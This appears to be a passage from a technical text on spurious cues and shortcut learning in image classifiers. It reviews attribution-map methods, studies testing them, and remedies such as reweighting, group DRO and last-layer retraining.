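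The researchers had calf images from two devices, covering 295 people. Of these, 153 had peripheral artery disease, which narrows the arteries of the legs. After extensive corrections to remove the marks left by the devices, a network could still identify the device perfectly. It was almost perfect even when given only patches of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, if it had measurements at several laser wavelengths.

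They then varied how closely the device was linked to the disease in the training data. Their measure of the link runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no link. The link between the watch and the platforms in the running example is 0.9. At a strength of 0.5, about three quarters of the patients' images come from one device and about three quarters of the healthy volunteers' images come from the other. A network trained on such data did well when the test images had the same link, but its performance fell steadily as the link in the test images weakened or reversed. It tended to classify images from one device as diseased and images from the other as healthy. Training with a link of only 0.25 produced some bias, and training with a perfect link made the network's answers depend entirely on the device.

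A network trained without the link between device and disease treated both devices alike, although the device was just as recognisable in its training images. Bender and colleagues therefore distinguish a trace's *detectability* from its *utility* for predicting the label. This is why recognising a dataset does not prove harm. They point out that the device was much easier to recognise than the disease (AUC only about 0.77), so even a modest link between them made the device a useful shortcut. The two devices were different versions of the same model, however, and identical machines might be harder to tell apart.

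The other study used X-ray diffraction, which reveals a material's crystal structure from the way it scatters X-rays. According to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*, Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University trained two networks to estimate the proportions of two crystal forms in a titanium alloy. Both networks had already trained on ImageNet, and one had also trained on simulated diffraction patterns, before the researchers trained both on the same 250 real patterns. *Exploring 2D X-Ray Diffraction Phase Fraction Analysis with Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Yue, Mehdi and colleagues, describes the group's earlier work with simulated patterns.

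The two networks were about equally accurate in ordinary tests. Robustness tests and attention maps showed that the network trained without simulated data relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the other relied on the Bragg reflections, the spots or rings that the crystal structure produces. Noise can predict composition only if the two vary together in the 250 patterns, perhaps because the laboratory measured similar samples in the same session. Radar Digital doesn't report a cause, and without knowing it, no one can predict when the network trained without simulated data would fail.

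### The tank story

The best-known example of an acquisition artefact is probably fictional. In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network to find camouflaged tanks, and it gets every test photograph right. It then fails in the army's own trials because all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and all the pictures of empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather rather than the tanks.

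The writer Gwern Branwen collected many versions of the tank story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, and they contradict one another. In some, the network separates tanks from empty forest; in others, American tanks from Russian ones; and in another, real tanks from plywood copies. Depending on the version, it learns the weather, the angle of the shadows, or a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. The tanks are under cloud in one version and in sunshine in another.

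Branwen and several others searched for an original source for more than five years and found only people citing each other. The versions he collected go back to 1992, and he also found two related anecdotes from the 1960s. He thinks the story probably began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s about some early neural network research. Fredkin was speculating about what might have gone wrong, but according to Branwen, the researchers had built their training set in a way that avoided the problem.

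A similar story about wolves shows how such a legend can develop. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that used snow in the picture to tell wolves from dogs, to test whether people would notice the fault. By the following year, an article was presenting it as a network's accidental mistake. This doesn't rule out an unpublished military experiment, and in 2011 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told the film-roll version as fact. But he didn't name the institution or the researchers, so his account is weak evidence.

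Branwen accepts that dataset bias is real, but argues that the tank story exaggerates it and distracts from larger risks, such as AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. He recommends using documented examples instead. Studies of image classifiers provide evidence about whether the story exaggerates dataset bias, but they can't settle whether wrong goals are a larger risk.

They mostly support him on ordinary photographs. The Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag in only some of its horse pictures, and ImageNet's compression settings are too weakly linked to its classes to matter much. Even the pneumonia network did far better than chance on images from Indiana. His view is less convincing for small medical collections, where one machine may have examined most of the patients. Bender and colleagues made a network ignore the disease completely, but only with a perfect link that they had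 created themselves.

The tank story also makes such faults seem easier to discover than they often are. In the story, the army notices at once because the network does no better than chance. The horse tags went unnoticed for years in a public collection that researchers worldwide were using, and the pneumonia network's score of 0.931 gave no sign of a problem.

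## Finding out which cue a classifier uses

Developers can look for the cue a classifier uses by making an attribution map of a single image, by sorting many images and checking what the misclassified ones have in common, or by changing a cue and running the classifier again. Only the last method directly measures how much the classifier relies on a cue, but developers need to have a particular cue in mind before they can test it. Attribution maps and sorted images are mostly useful for finding that cue.

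### Two ways to make an attribution map

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", needs only the classifier's scores and ignores how it computes them. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method, which works on one image at a time:

1. Divide the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, such as a piece of sky, a sleeve or the watch.
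2. Make many copies of the picture, each with a different random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its score for the class in question.
4. Give each patch a weight, so that adding up the weights of the visible patches predicts the score as closely as possible.
5. Highlight the patches with the largest positive weights.

Step 4 minimises the sum, over all copies, of

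closeness to the original × (classifier's score − predicted score)².

Copies with only a few grey patches count more than copies that are mostly grey. The result describes how the classifier behaves on one picture and similar copies of it, and may not hold for other pictures.

Adding up patch weights can hide how a classifier combines cues. Take the "edge and watch" and "edge or watch" rules from earlier, with a score of 1 for "platform" and 0 for "other", and suppose all four combinations of visible and hidden patches count equally. Under the "and" rule, the average score is 0.5 with the watch visible and 0 with it hidden. Under the "or" rule, the averages are 1 and 0.5. The watch gets a weight of 0.5 under both rules, and by symmetry so does the edge, so the two maps are identical even though only the "and" rule misses platforms when the watch is absent. Counting copies close to the original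 more heavily separates the rules to some extent, because it raises the patch weights under "and" and lowers them under "or".

LIME also can't show a cue that covers the whole picture. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro". Greying out a patch of such a photograph leaves the tint everywhere else. LIME would miss the compression setting of the railway company's archive for the same reason.

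Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method behind the horse maps, uses the network's internal arithmetic. It starts with the score for a class and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit's share of the score, called its relevance, goes to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 5 and received 8 from one unit and 2 from another, it passes 4 to the first and 1 to the second. In general, unit *k* passes to unit *j*

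relevance of *k* × (output of *j* × weight from *j* to *k*) / (sum of the same product over all units feeding *k*).

At the bottom layer, the relevance reaches the pixels and forms the map. If positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the shares can become enormous. One variant of LRP prevents this by adding a small number to the denominator, and another handles positive and negative contributions separately. LRP needs only one pass back through the network, whereas LIME took about ten minutes in 2016 to explain one answer from Inception, a large image network.

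A single map may not reveal a cue that matters in only some of a class's images. Researchers make maps for every image in the class, shrink them to the same size and have a program group those with bright areas in the same places. A person then has to inspect only a few maps from each group. Many maps with a bright lower left corner would suggest a cue like the horse tag. The watch would be harder to find this way, because wrists can appear anywhere in the frame, so the bright areas would not line up.

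### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether LIME helps people notice one. They selected 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow.

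Before the students saw any maps, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's maps for the same pictures, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

The maps probably helped, but snow was an easy test because it fills much of a picture and is simple to name. Nearly half the students had thought of it without a map. No comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without maps, so some students might have noticed the snow anyway. The experiment also didn't include a classifier that was free of spurious cues, so it couldn't test whether maps lead people to suspect cues that a classifier doesn't use.

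### Evidence against the maps

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested both of these points in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background as a cue to one class in a set of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To check that a network had learned the cue, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the cue, and as normal only if fewer than 10% switched for each of the three cues.

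They then made maps with four methods that, like LRP, work backwards from the score. On images with the tag, the maps of both faulty and normal networks highlighted it. For the dog photographs, the researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity over the four methods was 0.79 for faulty networks and 0.77 for normal ones. On images without the tag, the maps gave no conclusive sign of the fault. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even to someone who knew about it.

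Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Among participants who had not been warned about possible spurious cues, the median rating of the faulty classifier was 4 without any explanation and 3 with attribution maps, which was not low enough to reject the classifier. The warning did not lower the rating with maps any further. The median fell to 2 only when people had both the warning and a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a chosen concept. The user has to supply example pictures of that concept, and so must already suspect the cue.

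A more basic objection is that maps mostly highlight whatever stands out in a picture. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They trained networks on three versions of the collection. In one, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none. Networks trained on the unequal version learned to use the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on test images with the same imbalance but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the equal version scored 0.89 on both test sets.

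The researchers applied five mapping methods, including two variants of LRP, to the same test photographs with and without the watermark. When the watermark was present, the area it covered received about twice the average importance, whichever version the network had trained on. Depending on the method, the watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while the difference between training on the unequal and equal versions explained at most 3%. Networks trained without any watermarks gave the area even more importance than the others.

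The maps resembled the output of a simple edge-finding filter, which uses no trained network. The results also depended on how the software stored brightness. Clark and colleagues reversed the coding, so that dark pixels rather than light ones had the high numbers, and trained new networks on the same pictures. The new networks were about as accurate as the old ones, but several methods, including one variant of LRP, now gave the area less importance with the watermark than without it.

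Comparing many maps doesn't solve this problem. Clark and colleagues looked for the pattern that best accounted for differences between the maps of watermarked images. The watermark was clearly visible in that pattern, even for networks trained without watermarks. A bright spot shared by many maps may therefore come from the photographs rather than the classifier. The conclusion about the horse tag is safer because those researchers also removed the tag and pasted it elsewhere.

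Clark and colleagues used one common type of convolutional network and the default settings of each method. They also discarded the sign of each pixel's importance, so their figures don't show whether the watermark counted towards "dog" or "cat". A learned cue might differ most from a meaningless mark in that sign. There may also be a legitimate reason for a network to process a watermark, such as subtracting it from the fur underneath. A map that highlights the watermark would then correctly show which pixels were involved but still mislead someone looking for shortcuts. Neither this study nor the one by Adebayo and colleagues tested LIME, which is based on measured changes in the score.

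The main reply to Adebayo and colleagues is that maps contain more information than people can see in them. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, first criticise the similarity measures. In a simple test with drawn hearts and ovals, maps of random noise scored 0.97 on the measure for known cues, while perfect maps scored 1.00. For their own measure, they trained 100 networks to rely on a planted cue and 100 to ignore it. They trained another classifier to predict from a single explanation which kind of network it came from.

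This second classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the cue, when it used maps of networks trained on simple drawings, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 80% to 89% of the time when it used lists of the most influential training images instead. Maps were useful even for drawings without the cue, as long as the drawings belonged to the class in which the researchers had planted it, and the second classifier was right at least 84% of the time in those cases.

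This is good evidence that maps can in principle reveal an unknown cue. But the second classifier had learned from the explanations of 140 networks that the researchers had deliberately made faulty or sound. A developer who has one network and doesn't know what is wrong with it has no such examples. Cardozo and colleagues say that people often cannot perceive the information, which is consistent with the ratings from the 200 participants.

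Even an accurate map may show cues that people can't recognise. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues blanked out 95% of the pixels in small photographs from ten classes, keeping the pixels that best preserved a network's answer. The networks classified these reduced images as accurately as the full photographs, and with slightly more confidence, although the remaining pixels meant nothing to people. The pixels chosen for one network were mostly useless to others. One network classified its own reduced images correctly 94.8% of the time, but a second network of the same design classified only 25.8% of them correctly. Part of the effect may therefore come from tailoring the pixels to one network. However, new networks trained only on reduced images lost little accuracy on test images reduced in the same way.

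### Searching without a suspect

*Spurious Features Everywhere* describes a search through all 1,000 ImageNet classes for cues that nobody had named in advance. It uses the network's last layer before the scores, which represents each image as 2,048 numbers. To get the score for "hummingbird", the network multiplies each number by a weight for that class, adds up the products and adds a constant. Across the training photographs of hummingbirds, some of these products rise and fall together, for instance when there is a feeder in the picture. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical technique, finds such patterns and splits the score into separate parts, which the paper calls neural PCA components:

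score = constant + component 1 + component 2 + …

The researchers selected ten components per class. For each one, a program started with a plain grey picture and altered it to make the component's value as large as possible. If the resulting picture showed a feeder but no bird, and the network classified it as a hummingbird with high confidence, this strongly suggested that the network was using the feeder as a cue. This step requires a network trained to resist adversarial examples, because with an ordinary network it produces only noise.

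A person then examined the generated picture, the five training photographs with the highest values for the component, and their attribution maps. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, the list contained 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

In addition to using the maps, the researchers built a test set called Spurious ImageNet from real photographs that show a cue without the object, such as graffiti without a freight car. It has 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. A network that does not rely on graffiti should give these photographs lower "freight car" scores than it gives to real freight cars, for an AUC close to 1. Five networks trained only on the standard ImageNet collection had average AUCs between 0.63 and 0.88. The network used to search for the cues had the lowest average, but the others also responded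 to those cues, which suggests that the training photographs were largely responsible.

These figures don't measure how often graffiti would fool a classifier in everyday use. The researchers included a photograph only if at least two of four selected classifiers got it wrong, so the set consists of difficult cases. The set also tests only for false triggers, so it would not expose the "edge and watch" rule.

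PCA can also miss a cue that appears in nearly every image of a class, such as the watch in the platform photographs, because it finds differences between those images. If a cue adds a fixed amount to the score and appears in a share *p* of the photographs, the variance it causes is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This product is 0.128 for a feeder in 15% of the hummingbird photographs and 0.048 for a watch in 95% of the platform photographs, so the watch would cause less than half as much variance as a feeder that added the same amount to the score.

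Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, used a method that should be better at finding a cue as common as the watch, because it favours cues that occur in most of a class's photographs. They took the same layer of a similar network and selected, for each class, the five numbers, or features, that contributed most to the score on average. People looked at what each feature responded to and judged 630 of the 5,000 pairs of class and feature to be spurious, across 357 classes. When *Spurious Features Everywhere* compared the two approaches, PCA found the hummingbird feeder, which averaging had missed.

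Moayeri and colleagues then ranked the photographs in each class by their spurious features. For each photograph, they measured how many standard deviations each feature's response was above or below the class average, and took the mean over the class's spurious features. Photographs of otters in water ranked highest in their class, and those of otters on land ranked lowest. They measured a classifier's bias by the difference between its accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and the ten lowest-ranked test photographs of each class, which they called the *spurious gap*.

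All 89 models tested had a gap. Averaged over the classes, their accuracy was 10% to 30% lower on the photographs at the bottom. The models also tended to have large gaps in the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. The gap varied about three times as much between classes as between models. Like the results from Spurious ImageNet, this suggests that the training photographs matter more than the design of the network.

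In 15.7% of the classes, models did worse when the cue was present. For car wheels, accuracy was 54.2% lower on the photographs at the top of the ranking, which show much of the car as well as the wheel. The body of a car is a spurious cue for "car wheel" but a core feature of ImageNet's classes for cars, so a model may label the photograph as a car instead. Some of these labels are reasonable, since the photograph shows both.

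If a developer ranked the 1,000 platform photographs by how strongly they activate a feature that responds to the watch, most of the 50 without the watch would be at the bottom. The developer could find them by looking at perhaps 100 pictures instead of all 1,000. But the ranking wouldn't prove that the missing watch caused the errors, because the pictures without it may also have been taken by a different photographer with a different camera.

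Removing parts of the picture comes closer to testing what causes a prediction. Vision transformers treat an image as a list of patches, so researchers can leave a patch out of the list instead of covering it with a grey square. In *Detecting Regional Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers via Token Discarding*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) divided each ImageNet photograph into 196 patches, called tokens. They left out one patch at a time and recorded how much the network's confidence in the correct class changed. They then divided the largest change from a patch outside the box around the object by the largest change from a patch inside it. A ratio above 1 means the most influential patch was outside the box.

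The method found photographs in which a watermark mattered more than the object. Among photographs that all three tested networks classified correctly, ping-pong balls, ice hockey pucks and space bars had the highest ratios, with class averages from 2.6 to 5.0. The networks had the same design but different training. Their average ratios across all these photographs were 0.35, 0.64 and 0.68, so training can affect how much a network relies on a watermark.

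A high ratio does not always indicate a spurious cue. A ping-pong ball may fill only one patch, so a network could have good reason to use the table and the players. ImageNet also has separate classes for space bars and typewriter keyboards, although photographs of the two look almost the same. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the ratio as only a rough guide to spurious reliance in the later journal version, *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*.

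Leaving out one patch at a time can also miss a cue completely. Under the "edge or watch" rule, removing either cue from an image that contains both changes nothing because the other is still there, so both get an influence of zero. LIME would give both some weight because it hides several patches at once.

### Changing the cue

Once the developers suspect that the classifier relies on the watch, they can edit the watch out of platform photographs and paste it into others. The table shows invented results for a classifier that relies partly on the watch, using the 400 test photographs from earlier. Each edit has a control, which is a similar edit that does not involve the watch.

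| Edit | Photographs | "Platform" before | "Platform" after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the watch | 190 platforms with the watch | 186 | 133 |
| Erase a piece of sleeve of the same size | the same 190 | 186 | 182 |
| Paste in the watch | 190 other scenes without the watch | 4 | 23 |
| Paste in a bracelet of the same size | the same 190 | 4 | 6 |

Erasing the watch makes the classifier miss 53 more platforms. Erasing a piece of sleeve makes it miss only 4 more, so about 49 of the misses, or 26% of the 190 photographs, are due to the watch and not to the editing. Pasting in the watch causes 19 false detections, 17 more than pasting in the bracelet.

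Both edits, adding the watch and removing it, are necessary. Adebayo and colleagues measured reliance only by adding the cue. By that measure, this classifier would score about 10%, because 19 of 186 images switched to "platform" when the watch was added. That is far below the 85% they required for a faulty network, yet the classifier misses more than a quarter of the platforms when the watch is removed. A classifier that used the "edge and watch" rule would score zero.

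The test set has only 10 photographs of platforms without the watch, but erasing the watch from the others provides 190 more, each with an original for comparison. Editing can also explain a single error. If pasting the watch into the user's photograph changes the answer to "platform", and pasting in the bracelet does not, the missing watch is probably why the classifier failed.

The edits can themselves act as cues. Kang and colleagues blanked out parts of photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, and the network then labelled a corgi "doormat", a panda "soccer ball" and a brambling, a small songbird, "crossword puzzle". It had apparently used the blank squares as cues. *Spurious Features Everywhere* points out that cutting out an object along its outline leaves a hole with the object's shape. A round hole on a wrist might still look like a watch to the classifier. Software that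 fills the gap with plausible skin avoids the hole but can leave a faint smudge, and making a similar smudge on the sleeve controls for this only approximately.

An edit can also change too little. If the wearer is always in railway uniform, the classifier may use either the watch or the sleeve, in which case erasing the watch alone will have no effect. The developers would have to erase each separately and then both together. A cue such as the archive's compression setting cannot be erased, but they can resave all the test photographs at a different setting and compare the scores.

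Developers can let the classifier's scores determine the edit instead of choosing it themselves. The result is a counterfactual image, a copy with one property changed, which some developers also use for training. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, make such images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a list of numbers and rebuilds it from the list. Their program calculates how each number affects the classifier's score, then shifts the numbers to lower the score until it has dropped by 0.6 or starts to rise again. Because the autoencoder has learned to produce realistic faces, the result is usually a plausible face, rather than the original picture with faint noise added, as in an adversarial example.

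The researchers then show the original and the altered face to other classifiers and calculate

relative change = change in the other classifier's score / change in the first classifier's score.

A relative change near 1 suggests that both classifiers use the same features, and one near 0 suggests that they don't. This measure was tested by adding 30% of the score from a classifier for arched eyebrows to the score from a classifier for smiling. In the example image, the relative change for eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97.

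The method can also show that a classifier does not use a suspected cue. In the face collection, the labels "male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated, and so were the classifiers' answers. But altering a face to lower the "male" score had little effect on the "big nose" score, so the classifier for "male" apparently did not use the size of the nose. The labels "pointy nose" and "smiling" were only weakly correlated, but the relative change was high. Counting the training labels would have been misleading in both cases.

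The program would alter a platform photograph to lower its "platform" score, and a separate watch detector would score the picture before and after. If the "platform" score fell from 0.90 to 0.30 and the detector's score from 0.90 to 0.36, the relative change would be 0.54/0.60, or 0.9, which would be good reason to suspect that the classifier uses the watch. But an autoencoder may be unable to change one thing at a time. If it had learned from the same photographs as the classifier, it might remove the watch whenever it made a picture look less like a platform, even if the classifier ignored watches. It might also blur a small watch when it rebuilt the picture, before the program changed anything. Cohen and colleagues keep such blurring out of the measured change by comparing the altered face with a rebuilt copy of the original, but a watch lost in rebuilding can't be tested.

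Real photographs avoid both the editing marks and the side effects of an autoencoder. A developer could photograph the same platform twice from a tripod, once with the watch in view and once with a sleeve covering it. A few dozen such pairs, taken at different stations, would be better evidence than many more edited images. The method works only for cues that people can move or cover.

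## Reducing reliance on a known cue

Once the developers suspect that the network relies on the watch, someone can go through the 2,000 training photographs and note which ones show it. At three seconds each, this takes less than two hours. The developers then know which group each photograph belongs to, and can change the mix of groups, how much each group counts in training, or the photographs themselves.

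### Collecting the missing photographs

The most direct remedy is to photograph more platforms without the watch. Suppose the developers add 900, so that 950 platforms have the watch and 950 don't. Among pictures without the watch, platforms and other scenes are now equally common, so the watch's absence no longer counts against a platform. But among pictures with the watch, platforms still outnumber other scenes by 950 to 50. If the core features are right 80% of the time and independent of the watch, as in the earlier calculation, they can't outweigh odds of 19 to 1. The best classifier for this set would therefore still label a beach "platform" if the watch was in view. To prevent both errors, the developers also need 900 more pictures of beaches, streets and kitchens with the watch.

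Adding fewer photographs could be enough. In the earlier calculation, the best answer followed the more reliable evidence, so it follows the core features once the watch agrees with the label in fewer than 80% of the photographs. Adding 188 photographs to each small group is just enough, since 950 of 1,188 is slightly under 80%. But the watch would still affect the scores, and if it is easier to learn than the core features, a network may rely on it for longer than the calculation suggests.

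New photographs can also introduce a new cue. If one person takes all the new platform pictures with one phone, the network may learn to recognise watchless platforms by the traces that phone leaves in its images, and miss those in anyone else's pictures. The new photographs should therefore come from many photographers, each contributing to both classes.

### Discarding and reweighting

If collecting more photographs is too slow or expensive, developers can balance the groups they already have. They can discard photographs at random from the larger groups until every group is the same size as the smallest, or keep all the photographs and multiply each one's loss by a weight that is larger for smaller groups.

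| Group | Photographs | Left after discarding | Weight if reweighted | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform with watch | 950 | 50 | 0.53 | 500 |
| Platform, no watch | 50 | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Other with watch | 50 | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Other, no watch | 950 | 50 | 0.53 | 500 |

Either way, the watch is now equally common in both classes, so the network does best by relying on the core features. If predictions based on those features are right 80% of the time, average accuracy on the original mix falls from 95% to 80%, because the network no longer benefits from the watch's correlation with the class. Worst-group accuracy rises from 0 to 80%. In everyday use, by the earlier calculation, average accuracy rises from 50% to 80%.

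Discarding photographs leaves 200 of the 2,000, and the network has to learn what platforms look like from 100 of them. Tests on the Waterbirds data set suggest that losing this much data isn't ruinous. Sagawa and colleagues placed 95% of the birds in each class on a matching background of water or forest, which produced 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

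*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares discarding and reweighting images with ordinary training and with group DRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss. Balancing the groups by discarding images left 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

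| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5 | 79.7 |
| Reweighting | 87.6 | 84.3 |
| Discarding | 89.1 | 85.6 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 |

The three methods that use group labels scored too close together to rank, since repeated runs of one method differed by up to about three points. Because discarding data worked well, Idrissi and colleagues doubt the advice to "just collect more data". Their objection is fair when the new data would keep the old group proportions, but it does not apply to collecting new photographs for the small groups.

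All these networks had already trained on ImageNet, so they didn't have to learn what a bird looks like from 224 pictures. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trained smaller networks from scratch and measured accuracy on all images where the cue contradicts the label. On Waterbirds, discarding and reweighting again did about equally well, at 75.1% and 75.0%, compared with 67.4% for ordinary training. On a harder set with four classes of animals, discarding reached 59.2% and reweighting 65.4%, so discarding images can reduce accuracy relative to reweighting them.

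Reweighting makes each photograph of a platform without the watch count ten times as much, but a large network can still memorise all 50 of them. For linear classifiers, long training can remove the effect of the weights, because the classifiers approach the max-margin solution, which depends on which photographs must be separated and not on how much each one counts. Discarding photographs does have a lasting effect, because it removes most of those that the watch made easy to separate.

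Large networks behave similarly. When Idrissi and colleagues used only long training runs with a weak penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points with reweighting and 1.5 points with discarding, averaged over two image and two text data sets. Stopping early helps reweighting, partly because it then resembles discarding. Reweighting is often done by drawing photographs from the small groups more often. In the platform example, one pass of 2,000 draws would include each photograph of a platform without the watch about ten times, but only about 41% of the photographs of platforms with it.

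Ordinary training's 85.5% on Waterbirds is far above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues first reported. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the network with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, ordinary training lost 15.6 points across the four data sets, reweighting lost 17.2 and discarding lost 10.4. Knowing which photographs contain the cue therefore helps at least as much when choosing a network as when training one.

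Choosing between networks is unusually easy on Waterbirds because its validation set is balanced. Sagawa and colleagues balanced it deliberately, and they warn that a skewed set would make the choice harder and noisier. If the platform developers held back a random fifth of their 2,000 photographs for validation, they would have to choose between networks using about ten photographs of platforms without the watch.

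### Minimising the worst group's loss

Reweighting fixes the weights in advance from the sizes of the groups, but a group can be hard as well as small. Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, adjusts to that. It looks for the network weights *θ* that achieve

min over *θ* of max over groups *g* of (expected loss on group *g*).

With the earlier figures, a classifier that follows the watch with 95% confidence has a loss of 0.05 on the two large groups and 3.00 on the two small ones, for an overall average of 0.20. A classifier that follows the core features with 80% confidence has an average loss of 0.50 in every group. Ordinary training favors the first classifier because it minimizes the overall average, whereas group DRO favors the second because it minimizes the highest group loss.

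Sagawa and colleagues' training program starts by giving every group an equal weight. At each step it takes photographs from one group, multiplies that group's weight by *e* to the power of (step size × loss), and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts the network in proportion to the group's new weight. With a step size of 0.1, a loss of 3.00 raises a group's weight by 35% before rescaling, and a loss of 0.05 raises it by 0.5%. Training therefore keeps shifting towards whichever group has the highest loss.

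For models with a bowl-shaped (convex) loss, some set of fixed weights would lead to the same solution, but this isn't always true of neural networks. Sagawa and colleagues construct a small example in which the best compromise has a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives a worst loss of 1.0.

Group DRO does little, however, if the network can memorise its training set. Once the loss on every training photograph is near zero, the worst group's loss is too, and further training can barely reduce it, even if the network still misses platforms without a watch in new photographs. Group DRO therefore needs *regularisation*, any restriction that keeps the network from fitting its training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues tried a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger than usual, and, separately, stopping after one pass through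 the data. The table again gives worst-group accuracy on test images in per cent.

| Setting | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| One pass | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

The same restrictions made ordinary training worse. When a network can't fit every training image, minimising the average loss tends to concentrate the errors in the small groups. With the strong penalty, ordinary training got only 35.7% of the worst group right, even among the Waterbirds training images.

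Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. With group DRO and the strong penalty, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group in Waterbirds and 1.0 for the largest. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added *C*/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the group's size and *C* is a constant that the developer chooses. With *C* = 1, this adds 0.14 for a group of 50 photographs and 0.03 for a group of 950. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy by about three points.

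After a wider search over settings, group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, compared with 88.0% for reweighting and 63.7% for ordinary training. On CelebA, group DRO reached 88.9%, reweighting 83.3% and ordinary training 47.8%. Idrissi and colleagues found no clear difference between group DRO and reweighting on either dataset, so group DRO's advantage over ordinary training is much better established than its advantage over reweighting.

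Imperfect group labels can still help. In another CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with a lipstick label and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, for a total of 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% with ordinary training. Developers who labelled railway uniforms instead of watches might likewise get part of the benefit.

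### Retraining only the last layer

All these methods train the whole network to avoid the cue. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that retraining only the last layer, a tiny part of the network, can be enough. The method, *deep feature reweighting*, first trains the network as usual on the unbalanced photographs. It then replaces the last layer, which turns the network's 2,048 numbers for each image into class scores, with a new one trained on a small set of images in which all groups are the same size. The rest of the network stays unchanged. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% but lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

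A new last layer can only combine the 2,048 numbers differently, so those numbers must already have contained good information about the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by testing networks on birds against a plain grey background. A network trained on the usual mix of backgrounds got 73.8% of the worst group right on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained without any birds in the wrong setting got 38.4% and 94%. For comparison, a network trained only on grey backgrounds got 95.5% on the grey images. The first two networks had therefore learned to recognise the birds nearly as well as the third, but gave the background too much weight.

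Shah and colleagues trained networks on images of a digit stacked above a car or truck, and the networks relied entirely on the digit. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that a new last layer could recover the vehicle with high accuracy when the digit matched the label in 99% of the training images, but not when it matched in all of them. Exceptions too rare to change a network's answers may still be enough for it to learn the core features.

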